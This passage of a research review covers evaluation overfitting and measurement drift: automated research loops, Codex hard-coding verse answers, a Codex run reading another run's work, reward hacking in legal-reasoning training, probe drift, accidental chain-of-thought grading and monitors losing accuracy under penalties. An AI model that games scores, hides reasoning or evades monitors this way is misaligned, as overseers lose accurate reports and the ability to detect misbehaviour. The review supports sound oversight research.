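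δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here t is the round, p is the number of changes accepted so far, and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t−1, p) is the number of ways the p acceptances could have been spread over the earlier rounds.

The drawback is that later improvements have to be larger to be detected. With α = 5%, eight candidates per round, an evaluation set of 10,000 tasks, and systems that differ on 5% of those tasks, REUSE can reliably detect an improvement of about 0.8 points in the first round. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the improvement has to be about 2.2 points.

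Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with existing methods over 200 rounds, in which a language model repeatedly modified a program that classifies forest cover. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods brought no real improvement, while REUSE accepted no such changes. But REUSE's final result was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives, so accepting some worthless changes did little harm to the other methods' results, and the main benefit of REUSE here was knowing which improvements were real.

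### Automated research loops

AI agents can now run hundreds of experiments without supervision, editing code and keeping the changes that improve a score. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes this as a new, high-capacity form of adaptive data analysis, because the hypotheses, the code and even the data can change in response to one validation signal. As a safeguard, the paper freezes the chosen models and evaluates them once, after the search.

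A small search in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, shows why such a check matters. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It saw validation errors from six models, while the researchers kept a seventh hidden. Over 34 attempts, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, so, unsurprisingly, some of them fit six models almost perfectly. One hidden model is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the validation error of 0.01 points clearly didn't reflect the method's accuracy on new models.

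He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, studied longer searches in which a language model proposed edits to a training program and the loop kept those that improved an in-loop score. The researchers also measured related abilities with audit tests that the model never saw. When the loop optimised accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems, for example, they tested science questions and harder maths. Their "faithfulness ratio" is the gain on the audit tests divided by the in-loop gain. After 300 rounds it was between 0.38 and 0.49 on four tasks, so more than half of the apparent gain did not carry over.

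A low ratio could also mean that the audit tests were harder to improve. To check this, He and colleagues applied edits whose value they already knew. Twelve improvements from published training recipes averaged a ratio of 0.93, and none was below 0.82. Eight edits designed to help only the in-loop score, such as ordering training examples to suit the particular validation data, averaged 0.11. These controls are convincing where they apply, but only the language-model pre-training task had both kinds. The maths task had no edits designed to help only the in-loop score, and the other two tasks had no known improvements.

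Random search provides another comparison. It drew edits from a fixed collection that the language model had written at the start, so later proposals couldn't adapt to earlier scores. Its ratios were between 0.74 and 0.81. Multiplying each ratio by the in-loop gain gives the approximate gain on the audit tests:

| Task | Adaptive loop: in-loop gain | Adaptive loop: audit gain | Random search: in-loop gain | Random search: audit gain |
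|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (loss, nats) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Instruction tuning (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Maths fine-tuning (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompt writing (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Adapting to earlier scores roughly doubled the in-loop gain but added less than a point on the audit tests. With only three to five runs per task, the small differences in audit gain could be due to chance.

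Perhaps early improvements always carry over better than later ones, and random search just didn't get as far. Results from a modified loop make this less likely. The loop favoured neglected kinds of edit, rejected near-copies of earlier edits, and went back to an earlier version when the in-loop score and the audit tests diverged too far. Its in-loop gains were about as large as those of the plain loop, but its ratios were between 0.74 and 0.82. Because this loop consulted the audit tests every ten rounds, He and colleagues also used other tests that it never consulted. On these tests, the average ratio was 0.74 for the modified loop and 0.41 for the plain one.

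In the pre-training task, the plain loop at first tried many kinds of change. By round 200, 74% of the edits it accepted adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings. In one run it raised the number of warm-up steps from 200 to 240 and later lowered it to 220. This may be what went wrong, because such changes can slightly improve one validation score without making the model better at anything else. The problem also seems to grow with time. In a single run of 1,000 rounds on instruction tuning, the ratio fell to 0.31, compared with 0.46 after 300 rounds.

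### Memorised verses

An agent can also exploit an evaluation set much more crudely, by writing the answers into its program. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, saw this while developing an app that checks Quran recitations. The agents had to write a program that identifies the verses in an error-prone speech transcript and divides the transcript by verse. The score adds up the errors in identifying verses, dividing the text and rejecting recordings that aren't recitation, so lower is better. An empty program scores 2.

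Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each did three runs. In the first study, they optimised the score on all 258 recordings, and the failure reports included the correct verses. Codex reached an average of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code. But Codex's final programs each contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program also matched a particular garbled transcript to its answer. The instructions did not forbid memorising answers.

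For the second study, the team made four changes at once. They held out 107 recordings, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out set, and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's programs no longer contained any memorised verse numbers. The average scores were:

| Agent | First study, all recordings | Second study, training recordings | Second study, held-out recordings* |
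|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.078 | 0.069 | 0.121 |
| Codex | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.085 |

*Without the errors in rejecting recordings that aren't recitation.

Codex's error was about four times higher on held-out recordings than on the ones it had optimised, so the training score was still misleading even without memorisation. Yet its programs generalised better than Claude Code's, the opposite of what the team had expected after the first study. This comparison needs a caveat because the held-out set had only two recordings that weren't recitation. One Codex program misjudged one of them, which added 0.5 to its score and made Codex look worse overall.

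The study can't show which of the four changes ended the memorisation. Askarbekuly and colleagues are careful about this in their discussion and propose an experiment that varies only whether the agents know about the held-out set. But in their conclusion they write that memorisation disappeared with "one paragraph of disclosure", a claim their design can't support. Removing the answers from the failure reports might have been enough.

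The runs also had to be isolated from each other. In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run used a shared version-control database to read a Claude run's unfinished work. The team discarded the affected runs and repeated them in separate copies. Thresholdout and REUSE both depend on this kind of separation because their guarantees assume that information about the evaluation data reaches the search only through the permitted answers.

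The team then chose the program with the best held-out score, 0.079, and put it into the app. That score is optimistic because it is the best of twelve programs' scores, including six from programs contributed by two other agents. The bias from a single choice is probably small, but it would grow if the team kept improving the program against the same 107 recordings.

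## Telling real improvement from a changed instrument

Suppose a probe for harmful responses flags 21% of a model's output. Developers add its reading to the loss as a penalty, and after training the probe flags only 6%. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The penalty made the model less harmful.
- The penalty changed the relation between the probe's reading and harmfulness, so equally harmful responses now get lower readings.
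- Ordinary training moved the model away from the data on which developers calibrated the probe, and this would have happened without the penalty.
- The model became less harmful for a reason unrelated to the probe's information. For example, any extra term in the loss might have slowed down learning from bad data.

Several of these can be true at once, but they predict different results when developers label some responses independently and run comparisons:

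| Explanation | Independent labels | Relation of reading to labels | Run without the feedback | Run with scrambled feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback improved the model | Better | Same | No improvement | No improvement |
| The feedback changed the instrument | No better | Changed | Relation stays the same | Relation stays the same |
| Ordinary training changed the instrument | No better | Changed | Relation changes as much | Relation changes as much |
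| The intervention helped for another reason | Better | Same | Little or no improvement | Similar improvement |

Scrambled feedback resembles the real signal but carries no information about the model.

### Shifted readings and lost separation

An instrument change can be easy or hard to repair. Suppose the probe's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless responses and 3.75 for harmful ones. The usual measure of how well such readings separate two groups is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages in standard deviations:

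d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

If the groups have different spreads, σ² is the average of their variances. The difference between a random harmful reading and a random harmless one then has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, in units of σ. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A d′ of 3.75 gives an AUROC of 0.996, and a d′ of 1.25 gives 0.81. The formula requires normal distributions, though AUROC itself doesn't.

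If 20% of responses are harmful, the average reading is 0.75. Three quite different changes would lower it to 0.25:

| | Before | Fewer harmful responses | All readings 0.5 lower | Harmful readings 2.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 20% | 6.7% | 20% | 20% |
| Average reading | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Responses flagged at a threshold of 2 | 21% | 9% | 18% | 6% |
| Harmful responses caught | 96% | 96% | 89% | 23% |
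| d′ | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| AUROC | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.81 |

The share of flagged responses falls furthest in the last column, where the model is as harmful as before and the probe misses most of the harm.

Lowering the threshold to 1.5 restores the original performance when all readings fall by 0.5, but no threshold restores it when only the readings for harmful responses fall. In that case, catching 96% of harmful responses would require a threshold of −0.5, which would also flag 69% of harmless ones.

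AUROC can make a loss of separation look small, because it changes little near its maximum. If d′ falls from 3.75 to 3, AUROC falls only from 0.996 to 0.983, but a threshold that flags 1% of harmless responses now catches 75% of harmful responses instead of 92%.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, shows that the average shift can be a poor guide to lost separation. Anand made 1,000 edits to individual facts in a model's parameters, then tested the model on facts that no edit had touched. The reading was how strongly the model preferred an answer in a supplied document over the answer stored in its parameters.

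One editing method, MEMIT, raised the median reading by 1.69, making the model more credulous. Random noise that did slightly more damage to general ability raised it by 1.25, so general damage could explain most of the shift. But MEMIT also reduced the spread of readings across facts to 62% of its original value, while the noise left it almost unchanged.

A smaller spread is harmless by itself, since halving every reading would preserve their order. Anand therefore also measured whether the model was still most confident where it was right. The score, where higher is worse, rose by 0.102 with MEMIT and by 0.107 with a gentle form of fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning had moved the median by 8.47 in the opposite direction and left accuracy on a general knowledge test unchanged.

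### Drift without a feedback loop

Ordinary training can worsen a probe's performance even when the probe has no influence on that training. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested frozen probes, which developers fit once and then keep using, after later changes to the model. Fine-tuning reduced AUROC by a median of about 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the method. The drop was large by the paper's definition in 43% to 54% of cases, and probes for private information were affected most. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less precision, rarely caused such drops.

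*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found mainly a calibration problem. After an update, the old thresholds no longer gave the intended false-positive rates, but fitting a new probe changed AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01. The paper calls this result descriptive because the rule for interpreting it was set afterward. It also describes work on compressed models in which subtracting the new model's average activations restored most of the lost detection at the old threshold, without changing the probe's weights.

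A third problem lies between these two: the frozen probe no longer separates examples with the property from those without it, but the model's activations still contain the information. The same paper cites Duan's finding that retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that frozen ones had lost. A low AUROC for a frozen probe therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the property.

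Thresholds can also fail when the model hasn't changed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents had a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases. The calibration data gave an upper confidence bound of 8.92%, but the monitor flagged 18.67% of harmless cases in the test data. If both datasets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result this high would have been about 0.2%. The paper attributes the result to a mismatch between the datasets. After closed-loop training, developers could easily blame the loop for a false-positive rate of twice the target, so they need to know how large such mismatches are without closed-loop training.

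### A diagnostic outside the reward

A diagnostic with no weight in training can also fail through spillover from the reward. *Better Call Reward*, the study of legal reasoning discussed earlier, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for citations, legal jargon and length. Its designers also logged a "Confidence Theater Score", meant to measure how lawyerly a response looked. With their baseline values filled in, the score is

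σ([0.40(c − 0.25) + 0.35(j − 0.29) + 0.25(w − 10.8)] / 10.8)

where σ is here the logistic function, c the number of citations, j the number of jargon terms and w the number of words.

This formula's score depends mostly on length. A two-word answer scores about 0.45, one of 107 words (the average before training) about 0.90, and one of 193 words (the average afterwards) about 0.99. Adding ten citations to the 193-word answer would raise its score by less than 0.01. Because the reward favored longer answers, training pushed responses to the 256-token limit. On 84 held-out questions, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training, and nearly all were close to 0.99 afterwards.

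The paper concludes that a diagnostic for reward hacking must be structurally independent of the reward. That is good advice, but the score had two other problems. Ordinary responses already scored near the maximum before training, which left little room for the score to rise. And after training, only one of the 84 responses contained a correct answer that the software could find, so no diagnostic could have correlated much with correctness. The average score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 on a larger test set, which was a reasonable warning that the style had changed, but the score couldn't help tell good responses from bad ones.

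Even accuracy, the supposed ground truth, may have come to measure something different. On the larger set, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, but the share of responses with a properly formatted answer also fell, from 90% to 11%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, where the token limit could cut it off. Among the roughly 35 responses that did contain an answer, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training. That sample is too small to show that legal reasoning survived, and the study used only one model and one seed. Repeating the test with a higher token limit would show how much of the fall came from missing answers.

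### Labels and matched runs

The most direct check is to label a random sample of responses by a method that training did not use. In the example with the harmful-response probe, 200 labelled responses before training and 200 after would be enough to tell the three changes apart. The standard error would be about 3 percentage points for the fall in harmful responses from 20% to 6.7%, and about 0.04 for an AUROC of 0.81. A shift of 0.5 in the harmless readings would also be obvious, since the standard error of their average would be about 0.08. The sample has to include responses that the probe didn't flag, because after a loss of separation the probe misses 77% of the harmful ones.

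Fresh test data can serve the same purpose when a program can check the answers. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) studied an agent that modifies itself and keeps changes that pass a test. Over six runs, its score rose by 0.006 on the tests used for acceptance and fell by 0.049 on fresh tasks. The paper argues that regression to the mean is not a rival explanation, because accepting changes by a noisy score is what inflates that score. It also rules out evaluation noise. That seems too confident, because at a success rate of around 25%, the average of six measurements on 60 tasks each has a standard error of about 0.02, and the starting score is uncertain too.

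Developers can use labels to tell whether the model and the instrument changed. To tell whether the feedback caused those changes, they also need an open-loop run with the same starting model, data, seeds and budget. Suppose a probe's AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.81 in the closed-loop run but only to 0.95 in the open-loop run. Ordinary drift then accounts for about 0.04 of the closed-loop fall, and feedback for about 0.14.

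This subtraction can mislead if one run moved the model much further than the other. Anand dealt with a similar problem by adding random noise at five strengths to see how much harm to expect at each level of general damage. Developers could compare checkpoints matched on KL divergence from the starting model as well as on number of steps.

*Agentic Visual Generation* (2026), which covers agents that generate and revise images, recommends comparing matched pairs of versions with the same goal and budget, where only one version can observe the intermediate images. It warns that a better final score can come from sampling repeatedly, choosing the best of many attempts, or using the same evaluator to guide the agent and judge the result, none of which requires the agent to have diagnosed or repaired anything.

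Compared methods should also have the same access to extra information. He et al. tested an automated research loop that consulted audit tests every ten rounds, and they gave simpler versions the same access. The share of the in-loop gain that carried over to the audit tests was 44% for the plain loop, 67% for a plain loop that could revert changes after a bad audit, and 79% for the full method. The full method without audits reached 71%, so access to the audits can't explain the whole improvement.

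The full method probably didn't exploit the audit tests either. Its share was 5 points lower on separate tests it never used, but the share also fell by 3 to 4 points on those tests for the versions without audits.

### Delayed, clipped and scrambled signals

An open-loop run removes the feedback and all its side effects together. To separate the two, developers can keep the feedback but corrupt its content in a specific way.

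With a delayed signal, the controller receives the reading from, say, 200 steps earlier. If the run does as well as before, the benefit didn't depend on a quick response, and a fixed schedule might have been enough. A worse result is hard to interpret, because delay can make a controller unstable. For example, a controller that corrects the reading by 1% of the error at each step produces growing oscillations if the delay exceeds about 157 steps. A safer option is to replay the coefficients that a controller chose in another run, which gives training a realistic sequence that doesn't depend on its current state.

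A **clipped** signal gives no further reward once the reading reaches a chosen value, such as the best value in ordinary runs. If an unclipped run reaches a much better reading than a clipped one, but the two models do equally well on independent labels, the extra improvement probably came from a change in the instrument. If the probe also separates harmful from harmless responses better in the clipped run, developers have a good reason to keep the cap.

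A **random** signal keeps the typical size and variation of the readings but breaks their connection with the responses. In reinforcement learning, developers can create one by shuffling a probe's scores among the responses to each prompt. Any remaining benefit can't come from how the probe scored individual responses. This control is needed because even meaningless feedback can appear to help, as Chen and colleagues' coin-flip rewards sometimes did in maths.

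*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) compared a model trained on a teacher's choices with control runs that used the same prompts, data order, optimiser and number of updates, and changed only the labels. After a simple shuffle, some labels will still agree with the teacher by luck. The strictest control therefore made exactly half the labels disagree with the teacher, while keeping the overall mix of labels and the difficulty of the prompts the same. With two possible choices, half is the agreement expected by chance.

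Scrambled controls can overturn a result. In Anand's study, an aggressive form of fine-tuning roughly halved the spread of readings after 100 edits. The scrambled control, which trained each edit towards the answer for a different fact, reduced it by about as much (ratios of 0.45 and 0.49). Anand concluded that the effect came from fine-tuning itself and removed it from the main results. At 1,000 edits the same control was useless because so many incoherent facts destroyed the model, so scrambled controls also need to be checked for this kind of damage.

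A plausible signal can also be worse than a random one. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) replaced a language model's decoder, which turns internal states into words, with a simpler one. They then corrected half of the simple decoder's errors in each text. Correcting rare words first gave better text scores than correcting the same number of errors at random, but correcting the words on which the original decoder was least confident first gave worse scores than random correction. Because the original decoder scored better overall than the simple one, the confidence rule might have looked useful without the random comparison.

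### A placebo for diagnostic feedback

When a language model acts as the controller, feedback can also work through general advice. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, using a system that designs rewards for agents in small grid worlds. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes a reward function, an agent trains on it for 500 episodes, and automatic rules check for problems. For example, if the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the software warns of reward hacking. The model then revises the function, up to three times.

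The team compared three kinds of feedback. All of them included numbers such as the success rate. The full version added a list of common failures and specific warnings about the current run. The static version kept the list but removed the warnings, which makes it a placebo for the diagnostic part. Average success rates over ten seeds were:

| Feedback | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
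| Numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Numbers and list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

The static version achieved about two thirds of the full version's advantage over numbers alone on DoorKey and almost four fifths on KeyCorridor. The remaining gaps of 10 and 16 points could be due to chance, since their 95% intervals run from −2 to 30 and from −14 to 47. On DoorKey, one seed that reached 1% with the static version and 100% with the full one accounts for 9.9 of the 10 points. The warnings may well have made that run succeed, but a second attempt with the same static feedback might also have succeeded.

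A stricter comparison included the same list and a complete description of the programming interface in the first request, then tested whether revising the function still helped. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The study also accidentally compared two versions that were in effect identical. In a set of reruns with three seeds, removing the rule that detects a learning plateau reduced success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%. But this rule only applies after 1,000 episodes and the trial runs had 500, so it could never have issued a warning, and the 53-point gap was chance. Removing the reward-hacking rule raised success from 71% to 100% in the same set. The team suspects that this rule had been giving false alarms, but the 29-point gain is smaller than the gap that chance produced. Running the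 same condition twice is an easy way to find out how large a difference must be before it counts as evidence of a real effect.

A placebo also has to be believable. In neurofeedback, people try to change a signal derived from their own brain activity, while a control group receives a sham signal. *The nature of alpha modulation through neurofeedback* (2025) checked whether participants could tell real feedback from sham, and the two groups reported similar feelings of control. A language model that receives random warnings might respond to contradictions between the warnings and the numbers. Replaying warnings from another run with similar numbers would reduce this problem.

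### Reasoning exposed to graders

OpenAI had to separate these explanations after it accidentally let graders read models' chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Graders are language models whose scores contribute to the reward. OpenAI monitors chains of thought for misbehaviour and tries to avoid strong optimisation pressure on them, since a model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. Its staff found the mistake with a new system that scans training runs for it, and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

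*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which Redwood had seen in an early draft. The review reports that Anthropic made the same kind of mistake, exposing reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models.

OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores. Graders that saw it disagreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without it disagreed when their prompts differed slightly. This rules out a large effect. But Redwood points out that if the two graders without the reasoning disagreed 3% of the time, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would be hard to detect.

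A small effect could still matter in a large run. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete recorded attempts at a task). If the reasoning changed 1% of those scores, it influenced 0.015% of the run. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would make this share 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly such training makes reasoning harder to monitor.

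OpenAI also found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI computes this score, called g-mean². It is essentially the share of bad cases that a monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases that it doesn't flag. In some tests, the model gets each problem 30 times with an intervention meant to cause bad behaviour and 30 times without. The score previously included every problem on which the behaviour was more frequent with the intervention, since otherwise the monitor has nothing to detect.

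This rule had produced a false alarm in an earlier run, when the score on a test for sandbagging (deliberately poor performance) fell late in training. The intervention had mostly stopped working, which made it seem that the model was hiding its sandbagging. Even if the true rate is 30% with and without an intervention, the measured difference has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so many problems seem to show an effect by chance. On those problems, the monitor is counted as missing sandbagging that didn't happen.

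Guan and colleagues now use 18 of each set of 30 samples to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect, and compute the score from the other 12. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, so those steps should have no score.

An unchanged monitorability score is therefore evidence against a large loss of monitorability in the behaviours it tests, but it is weak evidence about rare statements outside the tests. Redwood imagines that a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and that the grader gives only those trajectories a worse score. They would make up about 15 in every million trajectories in the run. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

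To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such statement, someone would have to read about 3,000 affected trajectories from before the model learned to stop. Redwood thinks OpenAI staff may well have read enough to notice. It also expects that such a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be evidence that the model had bad goals.

OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the exposure and again found no effect on the score. This rerun is a matched open-loop run, so it can reveal changes that a constant score hides. If ordinary training had raised monitorability by 5 points and the exposure had lowered it by 5, the score would have stayed flat in the original run but risen in the rerun. The comparison still depends on the same score, so it would miss a change in rare statements unless someone counted them in both models.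 OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also described experiments that deliberately trained on the chain of thought. All but one applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model had, without changing the properties under study. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but suspects that others might change faster. It proposes repeating the experiments with properties closer to the real concern, such as how often a model mentions bad intentions.

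Redwood thinks the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern about deployment that the accident would otherwise have caused. Redwood also sees perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or other worrying content. Both figures are judgements that rely partly on trusting statements by OpenAI for which the public evidence is incomplete.

The reasoning may also have become less informative for other reasons. Redwood mentions training on the outputs of earlier models, which may pass on their habits, and spillover from rewards on final answers. If the original run and the rerun both include these influences, equal scores can't rule them out. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase models' ability to control what appears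 in their reasoning. Better pre-training also lets them solve more problems without writing out reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute are consistent with this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Given this trend, a later model could be harder to monitor than an earlier one even if no grader had ever read its reasoning. Comparing model generations is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of an accident like OpenAI's.

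## Ways to keep a measurement apart from the training signal

Matched runs and independent labels can reveal an instrument change after it has happened. To prevent one, researchers have proposed several practices, each of which blocks only some of the paths between a diagnostic and training. Most of these practices also give up something useful, such as an early warning or a reward that is easy to compute.

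### Recording without acting

The simplest practice is to log a diagnostic and let nothing in the run depend on it. Training then can't optimise the reading through a penalty, a reward or a controller. Developers give up any improvements they could have made using the signal, and they may have to let a failing run continue, since stopping it because of the reading would be a form of selection.

Training can change what a measurement means even when the measurement is kept out of the training signal. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks, each with a flaw in the reward. In the coding task, a program could pass the two visible tests without solving the problem. In the maths task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third task, the model translated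 mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and any translation that compiled counted as correct. A second Qwen model monitored the chain of thought and judged whether the trained model was really solving the task. On the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when its verdicts had no effect on training. Adding the verdicts to the reward made its accuracy worse on all three tasks.

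Part of such a drop in accuracy can come from a change in how often the model cheats. Suppose a monitor catches 40% of cheating responses and clears 95% of honest ones. With those rates fixed, its accuracy is 92% if the model cheats 5% of the time and 51% if it cheats 80% of the time. But Anwar and colleagues also found that the statistical link between the reasoning and the answers weakened, so the reasoning had probably become less informative too.

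### Blocking gradients through the diagnostic

Developers who do want to train on a probe can stop gradients from passing through it. One way is to use the reading only as a reward. A stricter version also takes the activations from a frozen copy of the original model. The current model writes a text y, the frozen model with parameters θ₀ processes it, and the probe f scores the frozen model's activations h:

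r(y) = f(h(y; θ₀))

The current parameters θ don't appear in this formula, so a given text gets the same reward no matter how training changes the model's internal representations. The model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. This method requires an extra pass through a second model for every response.

Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B with frozen-model probes and reports 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself. The other 48 required running probes alongside the model to flag doubtful claims and prompt it to correct them.

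In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write exercises of the right difficulty for another model, the solver. An exercise was useful if the solver got it right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver is slow, so they trained a probe to predict usefulness from a frozen model's activations and used its output as the reward. Although the model it read was frozen, the probe was still part of the training signal. For the final evaluation, they ran the solver instead of using the probe.

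The probe's accuracy was only about 65%, averaged over useful and useless exercises. Training on the probe still raised the share of useful programming exercises from 10.1% to 20.0%. Training on the solver's actual results reached only 14.0% and used more than twice as many solver attempts.

The improvement in difficulty was therefore real, but about 74% of the exercises now belonged to a single topic, sorting and ordering, up from 32%. The reward contained no term for variety, and the solver's success rate didn't measure it. The team found the loss of variety because they also counted topics. Taking the lower score of two probes reduced the topic's share only to 69%, and the share of useful exercises fell to 17.3%.

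It is unclear whether blocking gradients makes evasion less harmful. In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant was less worried about probes that act only through the reward. Another disagreed, expecting that backpropagation through a probe would mostly defeat that one probe, while reinforcement learning would teach the model a more general evasion that also works on other probes. The second view is plausible for frozen readers, because the model can evade them only by changing its text, which most other diagnostics also depend on.

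### Holding one diagnostic out

Developers who hold a diagnostic out of training lose a training signal. It is usually a good signal, because a diagnostic that gives a weak one would also be a weak check. The practice fails if training on other diagnostics indirectly trains the model on the held-out one.

In 2026 Aether, an AI safety research group, measured such spillover directly. The team trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems. The model earned 1 point if its code passed a visible test, which it could also do by hardcoding the expected answer. The team subtracted a suspicion score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a coefficient, from that reward. The coefficient was 1 in many runs, and in others it was 0.5 or rose gradually from 0 to 1.

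Six diagnostics could supply the suspicion score. Four were language-model monitors, which used a weaker model (Claude Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.9) and a stronger one (DeepSeek-chat, 0.99), each with and without access to the chain of thought. The other two were linear probes, one fitted to examples of cheating on these problems and one to other data. In each penalised run, the team used one diagnostic for the penalty and only recorded the others. Control runs had no penalty.

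Both probes used a frozen copy of the original model, so any loss came from changes in the text, not from shifted representations. The team used d′ to measure how well each diagnostic separated cheating from honest code. For this analysis, they kept only runs where the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point.

| Diagnostic in the reward | Effect on separation by the held-out diagnostics |
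|---|---|
| None (control) | Most lost a little |
| Stronger monitor | Most improved, relative to the control |
| Weaker monitor | The probes lost separation |
| Probe | All the language-model monitors lost a lot; the other probe perhaps lost less |

The other diagnostics may have improved only relative to the control runs. Those runs probably lost separation because the model cheated more and its code drifted away from the original examples. If the stronger monitor's penalty limited this drift, the other diagnostics would look better than in the control runs without being better than they were at the start.

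Spillover can be severe. In one run, the penalty came from the weaker monitor with access to the reasoning. By the end, the weaker monitors and both probes had a d′ of about zero, so they could no longer tell cheating from honest code. For the stronger monitor with access to the reasoning, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25. It still gave cheating code high scores, but its scores for honest code had risen, so the old threshold would now produce many false alarms. Developers would at least notice these, but they could easily overlook a detector that had stopped raising alarms.

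Across all the runs, suspicion scores for cheating code tended to fall together more than d′ did. A held-out diagnostic was therefore more likely to need a new threshold than to become useless, although the team was unsure how much to rely on this result.

The stronger monitor was very hard to evade. When its scores for cheating did fall slightly, the weaker monitor's scores fell by at least as much. If the same held for larger falls, a model that evaded the best monitor would also evade the others, leaving developers without a working holdout when they most needed one. This extrapolates from very few cases, and in many of them the stronger monitor's suspicion score was still 0.9.

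The experiment covers one model, one kind of single-turn task and a few dozen runs, and the error bars are wide. Aether warns against trusting any individual figure and says it could not have predicted even the direction of the spillover between probes and monitors. Another problem is that the 10% filter excluded runs in which the penalty deterred cheating. With the stronger monitor, the model started cheating only when the penalty was very low, so some of the difference between the monitors may come from weaker optimisation pressure.

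The probes in this experiment affected training only through the reward, and the language-model monitors still lost a lot of separation. That fits the prediction that models learn a general kind of evasion from reinforcement learning, but Aether had no comparison runs in which gradients passed through a probe. Aether recommends only that anyone who relies on a held-out diagnostic have evidence, or a theoretical argument, that training won't damage it.

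### Choosing diagnostics that share no features with the reward

Spillover should affect a diagnostic less if the diagnostic doesn't depend on anything the reward favours. In the legal-reasoning study, for example, a score that depended mostly on length became useless when the reward favoured long answers.

Independence doesn't make a diagnostic accurate, though. *Better Call Reward* also tested whether citations had a plausible form, which did not affect the reward. After training, its software found 12 case names, and all of them passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Telling real citations from invented ones would have required a legal database. Diagnostics that are both independent and accurate often need substantial resources, such as a database, human labels or, in Wolf and colleagues' case, many runs of the solver.

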